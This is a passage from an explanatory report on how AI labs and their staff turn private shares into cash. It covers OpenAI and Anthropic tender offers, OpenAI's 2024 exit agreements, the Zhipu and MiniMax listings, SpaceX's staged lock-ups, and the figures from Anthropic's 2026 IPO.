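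More than $9 billion of the estimated amount came from at least eight sales at OpenAI. This is consistent with the nearly $3 billion that Mascarenhas counted by early 2025 plus the $6.6 billion sale in October 2025. The remainder, a little under $5 billion, would be Anthropic's, which is consistent with reports that its 2026 sale fell short of the planned size. The estimate predates OpenAI's August buyback by two months, and adding the buyback gives the total of about $21 billion.

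The same article's comparison between OpenAI and the wider market is much less reliable. It cites Carta, which manages shareholder records for start-ups, for the figure that employees of private companies sold about $1.7 billion of shares in 2025. OpenAI's staff alone sold nearly four times that amount in October. Carta presumably counted only the sales it handled, so its figure can show that such sales are becoming more common but not how large the market is.

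### An employee with nearly everything in one stock

Suppose an engineer at a private lab has $300,000 in savings and vested shares worth $6 million. In three years the shares will either triple in value or fall by 90%, with equal probability, so their expected value is $9.3 million. The manager of a large fund with hundreds of investments would willingly hold them.

The engineer has only this one investment. We assume that losing half of their wealth would hurt them as much as doubling it would please them, which economists call logarithmic utility. With two equally likely outcomes, the guaranteed sum that the engineer would like just as much as the gamble is the square root of the two outcomes multiplied together.

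| Shares sold today | Wealth if the price triples | Wealth if it falls 90% | Equally good guaranteed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $18.3 million | $0.9 million | $4.1 million |
| $3 million | $12.3 million | $3.6 million | $6.7 million |
| $4.1 million | $10.1 million | $4.6 million | $6.8 million |
| all $6 million | $6.3 million | $6.3 million | $6.3 million |

The engineer does best by selling about two-thirds of the shares, despite expecting the price to rise. Holding all of them is the worst choice in the table, and the engineer would rather sell them all at a discount of up to 37%. A fund would buy at that discount or even at full price, so both sides want a tender offer.

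These figures leave out tax, which makes selling less attractive. They also leave out the engineer's salary, which would probably disappear in the same bad outcome that wiped out the shares, and that makes selling more attractive. A brochure for Anthropic's employees, Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), gives similar advice in words: people can believe in the company's future and still want to reduce their own risk. (Aspiriant is a wealth adviser, so it earns money when people take this advice.)

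The example also shows how much a tender offer reduces the engineer's reason to want an IPO. If the engineer has no other way to sell, a listing that lets them sell as many shares as they like is worth about $2.75 million to them. If they have already sold half their shares in a tender offer, the listing adds only about $150,000.

Tender offers are a much weaker substitute for a listing for the largest holders. If the engineer instead had $600 million of shares and could sell only $30 million, about four-fifths of the benefit of a listing would remain after the tender offer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake was worth around $30 billion, Moneywise reports. That is about a thousand times the $30 million limit. Altman has said he owns no OpenAI shares, so he would have no direct reason to want either kind of sale. Tender offers therefore do the most for ordinary staff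 and rather little for senior people with big stakes, who have more influence over whether the company lists.

### Do tender offers delay IPOs?

Press reports disagreed about what OpenAI's August buyback meant for its IPO plans. 金融界 described it as preparation for a possible IPO, while MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation* took it as a sign that a listing might not be imminent. OpenAI later decided to wait until 2027, which fits the second interpretation. But it had been preparing the buyback since March, months before it filed for an IPO, so the buyback can't have been a response to a decision to wait. The buyback probably made that decision easier for staff to accept.

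Wilson quotes Ken Smythe, who runs the share-trading firm Next Round Capital, as telling The Information that "Tenders are just a release valve for liquidity". He meant that employee share sales don't remove a lab's reasons to list. The labs' computing bills support this, since a lab that needs public investors' money to pay them will still need it after its employees have sold shares.

However, insiders can receive more money directly from a tender offer than from an IPO. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that existing holders received about $2 billion from the shares sold in the IPO, less than a third of what OpenAI's staff got in August. As at Quillmere, the right to sell on the exchange afterwards was worth much more.

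### Hiring, prices and resignations

Labs also use tender offers to make their pay more attractive to recruits. A candidate choosing between a private lab and Google must compare shares that may one day be worth a lot with shares they can sell within months. Regular tender offers narrow that difference. Javier Avalos, chief executive of the data company Caplight, told The Information that OpenAI's employees had held vested equity for a while, and that such companies feel strong pressure to let staff sell.

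There is little evidence that these sales help labs recruit or keep researchers. OpenAI enlarged its 2025 sale during the summer when Meta was hiring away its researchers with enormous pay packages, so the timing is consistent with an effort to keep them. However, The Decoder says OpenAI raised the limit from $10 million to $30 million because investors asked for it, presumably to get more shares. The venture firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for two years and OpenAI 67%. Anthropic was then holding its first buyback, while OpenAI had already run several. The companies differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that tender offers drive people away, but they were clearly not the main reason people stayed at Anthropic.

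A tender offer can also set a new price for the whole company. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $500 billion that October, in a deal where the company sold no new shares. Some of the buyers already owned OpenAI stock, so they benefited from a higher price. An investor with $20 billion of stock at the old valuation could buy another $1 billion at the new one and report a paper gain of more than $13 billion on the original stake. That incentive is a reason to doubt the price, but investors in the March 2026 round paid a good deal more, so the $500 billion does not look inflated in hindsight. The August 2026 price is weaker evidence of what outsiders would pay, because OpenAI was the only buyer and reused the valuation from its last round.

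A higher valuation also means that new recruits get fewer shares for the same pay, and that those shares have less room to grow. Someone who joined OpenAI in its first years as a business could see a hundredfold gain, but a recruit who receives shares at an $852 billion valuation would need the company to reach about $85 trillion for the same gain.

The drawback for the company is that people with $10 million don't need a job. There seem to be no public figures on how many of the 600 sellers have left OpenAI since October 2025. The limits on sales presumably help to keep staff, since most large holders still have far more to sell, and unvested stock gives them a reason to stay. The two-year holding rule does less to keep them, because it applies only to how long someone has held the shares. Former employees can sell too, so an employee can resign and wait for the next offer.

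Former employees can sell shares in the next tender offer only if the company lets them take part. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had kept the right to exclude them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested units.

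Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left that April without signing. He thought he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. His position was much like the engineer's in the example, except that OpenAI's terms also seemed to require him to give up equity to stay free to speak. Few people can afford to turn down such an agreement, and those who sign it can't warn others about it.

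Altman replied publicly that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would for this reason. He wrote that the provision should not have been in the documents, that he had not known about it, and that he was embarrassed. A few days later, Piper published company papers, including documents Altman had signed in April 2023 for the entity that held employees' equity. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he read every clause.

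The papers gave OpenAI two ways to punish a former employee:

1. It could cancel the person's vested units.
2. It could leave the units alone and keep the person out of tender offers.

Never inviting an owner to sell would have been nearly as effective as taking back the units. The units paid no income and had no other market, so the owner would have had a large fortune on paper and no way to spend it. OpenAI could also say truthfully that it had never taken anything back.

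OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove these terms from its standard exit papers. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had set a lower limit on sales by former staff than by current staff in tender offers, and that it now promised both groups the same limit. In the sale that winter, the limit was $10 million for everyone, but OpenAI guaranteed the full amount only to current staff.

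Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also included promises not to criticise the company. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and wrote that the company was removing the terms from its standard agreements and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so.

A listing largely ends this kind of power, because former employees can sell their shares on an exchange without asking the company once any lock-up has expired.

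### Shares promised to charity

The Currency reports that some OpenAI employees who reached the $30 million limit in 2025 put part of their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are investment accounts that the donor can use only for charity. Employees have a tax reason to give shares instead of cash. If someone sells $5 million of shares that cost almost nothing and pays 35% in tax, they have $3.25 million left to give. If they donate the shares, the charity gets the full $5 million, and the donor can usually deduct the gift from their taxable income.

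Anthropic offers "optional equity donation matching" in its job advertisements, adding its own shares to those an employee pledges to donate. According to staff, early employees could pledge up to half of their equity, and Anthropic would add three shares for each one pledged. It later reduced the match to one for one, on up to a quarter of the equity.

Under the original terms, an early employee with 100,000 shares could pledge 50,000 to charity. Anthropic would add 150,000, leaving charities with 200,000 shares and the employee with 50,000. The match dilutes other shareholders. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg writes that prospective IPO investors first saw the cost of the match in Anthropic's accounts, where the company reported it as a non-cash expense.

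All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026. At the Series H valuation, a 1% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $9.65 billion, and a founder who held one would have pledged about $7.7 billion of it to charity. No tender offer by either lab has been large enough to buy a stake of that size.

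A founder can keep the pledge by donating shares instead of selling them, but a charity can't pay for vaccines or salaries with private stock. Charities also have less reason than founders to wait for a higher price, since they usually want to spread their investments. Donor-advised funds often sell donated stock as soon as they can. Pledges like these therefore move shares from founders who can wait to charities that want cash, in amounts that only a stock market could absorb.

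Founders often hesitate to part with shares because they lose votes, but Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all of their wealth and still jointly keep 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Just before the IPO, the company gave their joint entity a single share that carries that vote and no claim on profits.

### Unapproved SPVs and tokens

Employees could sell only at set times and in limited amounts, but many outsiders wanted to buy. Brokers offered them stakes in SPVs that supposedly held Anthropic shares, and crypto companies sold tokens meant to track the share price. In 2026 Anthropic warned the public against SPVs and tokens it had not approved.

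A buyer of Anthropic's private shares may end up owning nothing. Like most private companies, Anthropic must approve any transfer of its shares. If an employee secretly sells shares to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), Anthropic can treat the sale as void and continue to list the employee as the owner. The SPV's investors then have at best a claim against the SPV, which has a claim against the employee. The same problem arises if the employee keeps the shares and signs a contract to hand them over after the IPO. Some sellers have no shares at all, which a buyer can't easily check because the company's list of shareholders isn't public.

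Even an honest SPV can be a poor investment when it invests through another SPV. For example, an investor might put $100,000 into an SPV that takes a 5% fee and invests the rest in a second SPV, which also takes 5% and buys shares at 20% above the latest official price. The investor's stake is then worth about $75,000 at the official price. If that price doubles and each SPV takes 20% of the profit, the investor receives about $131,000, while an employee who held $100,000 of shares directly would have $200,000.

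Token buyers are another step removed from the company. In mid-2025 the trading app Robinhood gave European customers tokens linked to OpenAI and said it had backed them with a stake in an SPV. OpenAI responded that the tokens were not OpenAI equity and that it had not approved any transfer of shares. Holders of such tokens normally have no vote, no right to see the company's accounts and no claim on the company, so they depend on the token's issuer to pay them.

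Anthropic's warning protected buyers from a real danger, but it also served the company's own interests. A company preparing an IPO needs an accurate list of its owners, partly so that the underwriters can get them to sign lock-ups. Unapproved sales also compete with the company's own tender offers. An employee who can sell privately at a higher price, with no limit, has little reason to wait for a tender offer, and the company loses control over who sells its shares before the listing and how much its staff cash out.

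## SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax: the first labs on the stock market, 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, became the first AI labs on a stock exchange when they listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. SpaceX followed in June, four months after buying xAI.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu, formally called Knowledge Atlas Technology, in 2019. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised Zhipu, describes its listing as the world's first IPO by a developer of large AI models. Zhipu sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each and raised about $560 million at a valuation of $6.55 billion, according to Baker McKenzie's *Knowledge Atlas Technology global offering and HK listing* (2026). These shares made up about 8.5% of the company.

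Zhipu needed the money from its IPO. In the first half of 2025 it had revenue of $27.3 million and a net loss of $329 million, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI seeks up to $640 million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). At that rate, the IPO would cover about ten months of losses.

As with Amazon, Zhipu's listing mattered more for the funding that came later than for the money raised in the IPO. Hong Kong generally bars a newly listed company from issuing more shares for six months. In July 2026, just after that period ended, Zhipu raised another HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) from new shares (Linklaters, 2026), about seven times what it had raised in its IPO.

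The size of this sale also suggests how far the share price had risen. Zhipu had about 440 million shares at the end of its first day of trading, when they closed at HK$131.50, up 13% from the IPO price. Hong Kong companies usually have standing permission to issue up to 20% more shares without a new shareholder vote. If Zhipu stayed within that limit, it sold at most 88 million shares and received at least HK$357 for each, three times the IPO price. Early investors whose lock-ups ended that month could probably sell at a large profit.

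MiniMax's IPO raised slightly more than Zhipu's. MiniMax sold 29.2 million shares at HK$165 and received $619 million, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*. The shares closed their first day at HK$345, as Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026) reports. Buyers in the IPO therefore had a paper gain of about HK$5.3 billion, more than the HK$4.8 billion they had paid.

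MiniMax's need for capital is less obvious. It raised $1.56 billion in seven private rounds, according to its draft listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong exchange's filing site. The first round was in December 2021 at a post-money valuation of $200 million, and the last was in August 2025 at $4.24 billion. When MiniMax prepared the document, it had spent only about 30% of this money, leaving around $1.1 billion, nearly twice what it later raised in the IPO.

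### Investors who could ask for their money back

MiniMax had another reason to list. Its private investors held redemption rights, which let investors make a company buy back their shares. In Chinese venture deals, investors can often use these rights if the company has not listed by an agreed date.

Under an agreement of June 2025, MiniMax's investors suspended their redemption rights just before the company first filed for its IPO. The rights would end permanently only when it listed. If the IPO had failed, the rights would presumably have returned, and investors could have reclaimed money that MiniMax was counting on for research. The listing removed that risk and converted 171 million preferred shares, 61% of the company at the time, into ordinary shares. An IPO can therefore make a company's finances safer in addition to raising money.

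Redemption rights also made MiniMax's losses look larger. Accounting rules usually treat shares that a company may have to buy back as a debt. When the company's valuation rises, that debt grows, and the company has to report the increase as a loss. MiniMax's investors paid $10.46 a share in one round and $12.28 in the next, so the company might report a loss of $1.82 on each share from the earlier round.

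Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* reports that MiniMax had lost $1.3 billion over four years, partly for this reason. But 30% of its private funding is only about $470 million, so a large part of the loss was probably non-cash.

Hong Kong also let MiniMax list very early. Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules normally requires a specialist technology company to have annual revenue of at least HK$250 million. MiniMax's 2024 revenue was $30.5 million, or about HK$238 million. It therefore listed as a "Pre-Commercial Company", a category for businesses below that threshold, and had to warn investors that it might fail without more outside funding.

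The exchange expected MiniMax's larger outside investors to keep at least half of their combined stake for six months. Alibaba, one of these investors, owned about 15% of MiniMax and is also China's largest cloud provider. MiniMax planned to spend part of what remained of the money it had raised privately on cloud services, so Alibaba may have been in a similar position to Amazon, as both investor and supplier.

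### How xAI reached the stock market

Investors in xAI got their listed shares through the February merger, in which SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion in SpaceX stock. Press reports at the time put the value of SpaceX without xAI at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company.

Elon Musk controlled both companies, so independent owners did not bargain over the price. If xAI had been valued at $125 billion, its owners would have received 11% of the combined company instead of 20%, and SpaceX employees with no xAI shares would have been better off. But an investor who owned 2% of each company would have owned 2% of the combined company at any price.

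Some investors owned stakes in both xAI and SpaceX. The investment firm Valor had led two of xAI's funding rounds, and its founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. Valor's funds held 503 million SpaceX shares before the IPO, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus from early June. At the IPO price, those shares were worth $68 billion.

After the merger, SpaceX had rockets, the Starlink satellite internet service, and an AI business made up of Grok (xAI's family of models), the social network X and large data centres. Its share price is therefore a poor measure of what investors think xAI is worth.

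### SpaceX sells 5% of itself

SpaceX sold 555.6 million new shares at $135 each on 11 June 2026, for a total of $75 billion. The underwriters then exercised their full greenshoe option to buy another 83.3 million shares, bringing the total to 638.9 million. At $135 each, those shares come to $86.3 billion, but SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives its proceeds as about $85.7 billion. The difference is probably the underwriters' discount. If so, they charged about 0.7% on the main offering, compared with the 5% that Quillmere paid.

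No existing holder sold shares in the IPO, as Quartz noted when SpaceX first published its prospectus. All the money went to the company. Employees had less need to sell because SpaceX had held regular tender offers for years.

The lead banks had their own reasons to want the IPO to succeed, because affiliates of all five were lenders or administrators on a bridge loan that SpaceX had taken out in March. A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace with longer-term money, such as the proceeds of an IPO.

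The listing also helped SpaceX make an acquisition. Within days, it exercised an option to buy the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion, entirely in SpaceX shares (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk can’t sell a single SpaceX share for a year*). That was 70% of what the IPO had raised.

SpaceX sold just under 5% of its 13.2 billion shares. Many people wanted the stock, so the small supply helped SpaceX get a high price. The shares opened at $150 on 12 June and soon reached $226. Most existing holders couldn't sell at those prices because of the lock-up.

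### Who could sell, and when

A standard lock-up would have made the other 95% of SpaceX's shares available for sale on a single day. Avery Marquez, who follows IPOs at the research firm Renaissance Capital, told Gerut that this "could be catastrophic to the share price if everybody wanted to sell". Airbnb, DoorDash and Snowflake had already released shares in stages during the IPO boom of 2020 and 2021, according to Sriram, a Reuters reporter. SpaceX went much further, with 15 release dates.

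The prospectus divides the locked shares into three groups:

- Employees and most investors held about 4.7 billion shares. Their lock-up lasted 180 days, with early releases.
- Some large investors agreed to a longer lock-up on about 1.8 billion shares. It ends after SpaceX reports its results for the second quarter of 2027, with early releases from the start of that year.
- Musk held 6.4 billion shares, including 1.3 billion that depended on performance targets and 350 million that he could buy with options. His lock-up lasts 366 days and has no early releases.

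Some press accounts give different terms for the large investors. Sriram, writing in May about the first public filing, described one-year restrictions on selling. Under the amended prospectus, they can sell 20% of their locked shares after the fourth-quarter 2026 results but must keep the last 20% until about August 2027.

The table shows the schedule for the 180-day group. The last two columns include the shares sold in the IPO but not shares issued since, such as those for Cursor.

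| Occasion | Date in 2026 | Shares released (maximum) | Total free to trade | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 12 June | 639 million | 0.64 billion | 4.9% |
| Second-quarter results | 6 August | 911.5 million | 1.55 billion | 11.8% |
| 70 days | 20 August | 319 million | 1.87 billion | 14.2% |
| 90 and 91 days | 9 and 10 September | about 365 million | 2.23 billion | 17.0% |
| 105 days | 24 September | 328 million | 2.56 billion | 19.5% |
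| 120 days | 9 October | 328 million | 2.89 billion | 22.0% |
| 135 days | 24 October | 328 million | 3.22 billion | 24.5% |
| Third-quarter results | two trading days after the results | 1.3 billion | 4.53 billion | 34.4% |
| 180 days | 8 December | 798 million | 5.33 billion | 40.5% |

An employee with 10,000 locked shares could sell 2,000 of them (20%) on 6 August. Another 700 (7%) became available on each of the five fixed dates from 20 August to 24 October, then 2,800 (28%) after the third-quarter results. That leaves 1,700 for the final release, which takes effect after the market closes on 8 December, as Carter (2026), in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*, reports. (Directors and other affiliates had to wait until 10 September for their first sales.)

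The employee would have been able to sell another 1,000 shares in August if SpaceX's stock had passed a price test. It had to close at $175.50 or more, 30% above the IPO price, on five of the ten trading days up to the second-quarter results. The stock had traded well above that level in June, but by the end of July it was at about $108. The extra shares, 456 million in total, therefore stayed locked until December.

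A price test like this lets more shares be sold when demand looks strong and holds shares back when it looks weak. But employees then have to wait longer when they might be most anxious to sell. The test also gives management a reason to want a high price just before the results. At most one of the ten days could reflect the results, so the test mainly measured expectations.

Some shareholders could sell before these dates. SpaceX reserved up to 5% of the offering (as many as 27.8 million shares, worth $3.75 billion at the IPO price) for employees and for people its executives chose, including their friends, families and business contacts. According to the prospectus, these shares had no lock-up, so the buyers could sell on the first day. Employees could also sell some shares on the market to pay tax on their stock awards. Goldman Sachs, the lead underwriter, had the usual power to release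 any holder from the lock-up early.

### What happened to the price

SpaceX's stock had already fallen nearly 20% below the IPO price before the first release, closing at $108.37 on 31 July, according to Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026). SpaceX still had the $85.7 billion, but investors who bought in the IPO and held their shares were down about $17 billion.

On 6 August up to 911.5 million more SpaceX shares, about 7% of the company, became free to trade. This more than doubled the float, to 12% of the company. (Axios mistakenly gave 12% as the size of the release.) At midday the stock was up 1.4% at $109.86, according to Reuters' *SpaceX stock climbs as shares available for trading more than double* (2026). By then roughly 210 million shares, worth more than $23 billion, had changed hands, equal to a third of the float before the release.

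Vested Finance's *SpaceX passes its first lockup expiry test with a $500 billion rally* reports that the company gained about $500 billion in market value over the following days, taking the stock back above $135. Employees who sold on the first possible day therefore got a lower price than those who waited a week or two.

On the morning of the second release, 20 August, the stock was trading at $135.91, down from the day before, according to Webull's *SpaceX's Second Unlock Hits*. The size of the fall is unclear, because it is 2.7% by Webull's percentage but 5.2% by its prices. The second release was only about a third as large as the first, so the number of new shares alone does not explain why the price fell this time and not on 6 August.

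Strong demand from small investors may have helped in August. Viraj Patel, a strategist at the research firm Vanda, told CNN in a story carried by KRDO that small investors had bought more SpaceX shares than they sold on every trading day since the IPO.

Index funds were another source of demand. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 7 July under a new rule that lets big listings in after 15 trading days. Index funds hold each company in proportion to its weight in the index, and that weight can depend on how many shares are free to trade. Releasing more shares for trading can therefore increase demand as well as supply. Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock* predicted before the August release that SpaceX's weight in index funds would probably rise significantly.

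### Research on lock-up expiry

In *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups at companies that listed between 1988 and 1997. Share prices fell by an average of 1.5% relative to the wider market over the three days around expiry. Average trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher. Both effects were much larger at companies backed by venture capital funds, which sold more aggressively than executives did.

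The fall is surprising because everyone knows the date in advance. Investors who expect a lower price should sell beforehand, so the price should fall earlier. One possible explanation is that insiders sell more than the market expects. Another is that betting against a stock usually means borrowing shares, which is difficult and expensive when few are free to trade. Optimistic buyers may then set the price until the lock-up ends.

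Alon Brav and Paul Gompers asked why companies have lock-ups at all. In *The Role of Lockups in Initial Public Offerings* (2003), they used 2,794 IPOs to test three explanations:

1. A lock-up is a signal. Owners of good companies accept a long one to show their confidence, because owners of bad companies would find it too costly to imitate them.
2. A lock-up is a commitment. It stops insiders from selling before bad news that they can already see coming.
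3. A lock-up benefits the underwriters, who can earn more fees by handling any sale that takes place before it ends.

The results supported the commitment explanation. Lock-ups were longer at companies where outsiders had more reason to worry about being misled. Underwriters were more likely to release insiders early if the share price had risen a lot, a practice that SpaceX's price test seems to put in writing.

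SpaceX's schedule also mostly fits the commitment explanation. Apart from the exceptions, insiders couldn't sell until the public had seen one set of quarterly results, and the largest batches of shares were released just after results, when insiders' information advantage was probably smallest. Anthropic, by contrast, let some holders sell on its first day of trading.

SpaceX's rise on 6 August is consistent with the average fall that Field and Hanka found, because a single stock's price moves too much for a 1.5% effect to be visible. Suppose three-day price changes typically differ from their average by 8 percentage points, a modest figure for a stock like SpaceX. The uncertainty in an average is this figure divided by the square root of the number of cases. For 1,948 companies, that is about 0.2 points, small enough to detect a 1.5% fall. The uncertainty would be 8 points for a single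 release and 2.7 points for the average of SpaceX's nine release dates in 2026.

SpaceX had published its first results two days before the August release, and no method can cleanly separate the market's reaction to them from its reaction to the new shares. The price had also halved since June. Webull had suggested that some of the fall came from investors selling ahead of the release, which a three-day window would not capture.

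The price move after one lock-up release can be a poor guide to the next. Facebook's stock fell by more than 6% in August 2012, when 271 million shares came out of lock-up, but rose about 12% in a day that November after a release of nearly 800 million.

### Musk's shares in June 2027

The lock-up schedule releases employees' shares in stages but all of Musk's at once, on 12 June 2027. His shares will roughly double the number that can legally trade. Jay Ritter told Gerut that he expects Musk to sell a tiny fraction of them, if any.

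Musk would find it hard to sell quickly in any case, because he controls the company and Rule 144's limits for affiliates apply to him. At 1% of the Class A shares, or 73.8 million a quarter, selling everything would take more than 20 years. If 500 million shares traded in a typical week, the limit would rise to that number and it would take about three. (He could avoid the limit by having SpaceX register his shares for sale, but that would announce his plans to the market.)

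Selling would also reduce Musk's voting power. Most of his stock is Class B, which has ten votes a share and normally converts to Class A, which has one, when he sells it. Across both classes, he held 84.4% of the votes after the IPO.

Musk can get cash without selling his shares. At Tesla, Gerut writes, he has mostly kept his shares and borrowed against them, which avoids capital gains tax. Lenders accept listed shares more readily than private ones because they can see the price and sell the shares if the borrower doesn't repay. Pledging Class B shares would normally convert them to Class A, but Musk has 849 million Class A shares as well, worth $115 billion at the IPO price. Once his lock-up ends, he can borrow against those without giving up any votes.

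## Anthropic's IPO, November 2026

Anthropic listed five months after SpaceX and broke SpaceX's record for the largest IPO. A few existing holders sold about $2 billion of shares in Anthropic's offering, whereas none had sold in SpaceX's. Anthropic's lock-up terms also let staff sell far more than $2 billion of shares from the first day of trading.

### Where the $119.5 billion went

On 17 November Anthropic was still planning a smaller sale. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the $74 midpoint. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investors ordered several times the number of shares on offer. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), an article on a small news site that draws on the final prospectus, puts orders at about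 six times that number.

On the evening of 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share and raised the number of shares on offer to 980 million. The underwriters then used their full greenshoe option to buy another 147 million. Seven companies also bought new shares privately at the same price.

| Shares | Number | Amount at $83 | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the IPO | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
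| Greenshoe | 147 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares in the IPO | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | the selling holders |
| New shares sold privately | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |

The IPO sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed on 20 November. Existing shareholders supplied 2.1% of the shares, compared with 26% in Microsoft's IPO and 28% in Google's.

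Existing holders did not sell more shares when Anthropic enlarged the offering. All 155 million shares added on the final evening were new, as were the shares in the greenshoe. In the Microsoft and Google IPOs, by contrast, existing holders had agreed to supply extra shares.

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees from the IPO and the private sale together, according to Zinner. It already had $131 billion before the IPO, and about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September. Even with no revenue, the $131 billion would have covered nearly two years of payments at that rate, so Anthropic, unlike Zhipu, was not running out of money. But its commitments totaled roughly $900 billion, and the $131 billion and the new money together cover only a little over a quarter of that.

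### The seven sellers

The selling shareholders were Anthropic's seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million. The underwriters' discount was about 0.65% of that, based on the net amount reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch story.

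The number of shares each founder sold equals $250 million divided by $74, the midpoint of the original price range. The founders presumably agreed on a sum of money and calculated the number of shares from it. When the price rose to $83, each received about $30 million more.

Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold about 1.4% of their holdings, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七名联合创始人拟在IPO中各套现2.5亿美元* (2026). That is close to the proportion Bill Gates sold in 1986 and Larry Page sold in 2004. Each founder kept around 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. Because the seven own nearly equal stakes and sold equal amounts, outsiders can't tell which of them most wanted to sell.

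No employee, supplier or venture fund sold shares in the IPO, although some funds had very large gains. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, cites a Bloomberg report that the investment firm Iconiq had invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and held a stake worth more than $26 billion. Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, none with over 5%, so choosing which of them could sell, and how much, would have been awkward. The founders also had to wait longest for their next chance to sell, which may be why they were allowed to sell first.

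Dario and Daniela Amodei both reported to the SEC that they sold shares to the underwriters at $83, a price the company had fixed before trading began. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026), one of two criticisms of the founders' sale that appeared within a week, wrongly describes them as selling while the price fell.

Novaknown objects that the founders sold at a price raised by heavy demand, while most of the public could buy only after trading opened, at a much higher price. That is true of most popular IPOs. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the offering for customers of retail brokerages, about twice the usual portion, but most small investors still couldn't get shares at $83. The founders didn't profit from the jump either. At the opening price, each founder's shares would have brought in another $96 million.

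### Suppliers buy $26 billion

The private buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Most of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. They would get their shares only if the IPO went ahead (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement*, 2026). For Anthropic, as for OpenAI under its original deal with Amazon, listing brought in money from private share sales as well as from the public offering.

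Nearly half of the $26 billion was money that two of the buyers had already promised:

- Google paid about $10 billion. It had previously agreed to provide up to another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions, and the purchase cut that to $10 billion.
- AMD paid $2.5 billion. It had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and the purchase counts towards that total.

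Zinner calculates that these two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional funding into cash. Anthropic got the money sooner and no longer has to meet the conditions, but the total available from Google and AMD did not change. Broadcom paid about $1 billion, which leaves around $12.5 billion from the other four.

The suppliers paid $83 a share, the same price as the investors in the IPO, who bought more than three times as many shares. This makes it harder to apply the usual worry about circular deals, that suppliers will accept a higher share price than other investors. The suppliers may still have influenced the price indirectly, since the IPO investors knew about the suppliers' $26 billion while deciding how much to order.

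The suppliers received non-voting Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public. Class N shares generally convert into Class A shares if a supplier sells them to an unrelated buyer.

### $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion

Press reports in the same week valued Anthropic at both $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion, using nearly the same share price but counting different shares.

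After the IPO, Anthropic had about 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares, according to MarketWatch. At $83 each, these 13.37 billion shares give Anthropic a market capitalisation of $1.11 trillion, the valuation usually reported for listed companies.

The larger figure is the fully diluted valuation, which also counts shares the company may still have to issue. 凤凰网 reported that this valuation would be $1.404 trillion at $78 a share, which implies 18 billion shares. At $83 a share, they would be worth $1.49 trillion. The two share counts differ by about 4.6 billion shares, worth more than $380 billion at $83 each.

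For comparison with the $965 billion valuation from May, $1.5 trillion is the better figure, because private funding rounds usually use the fully diluted share count. On that basis, Anthropic's value rose by about 55% in six months, though part of the increase was the new cash. Using $1.1 trillion would make the increase look like 15%.

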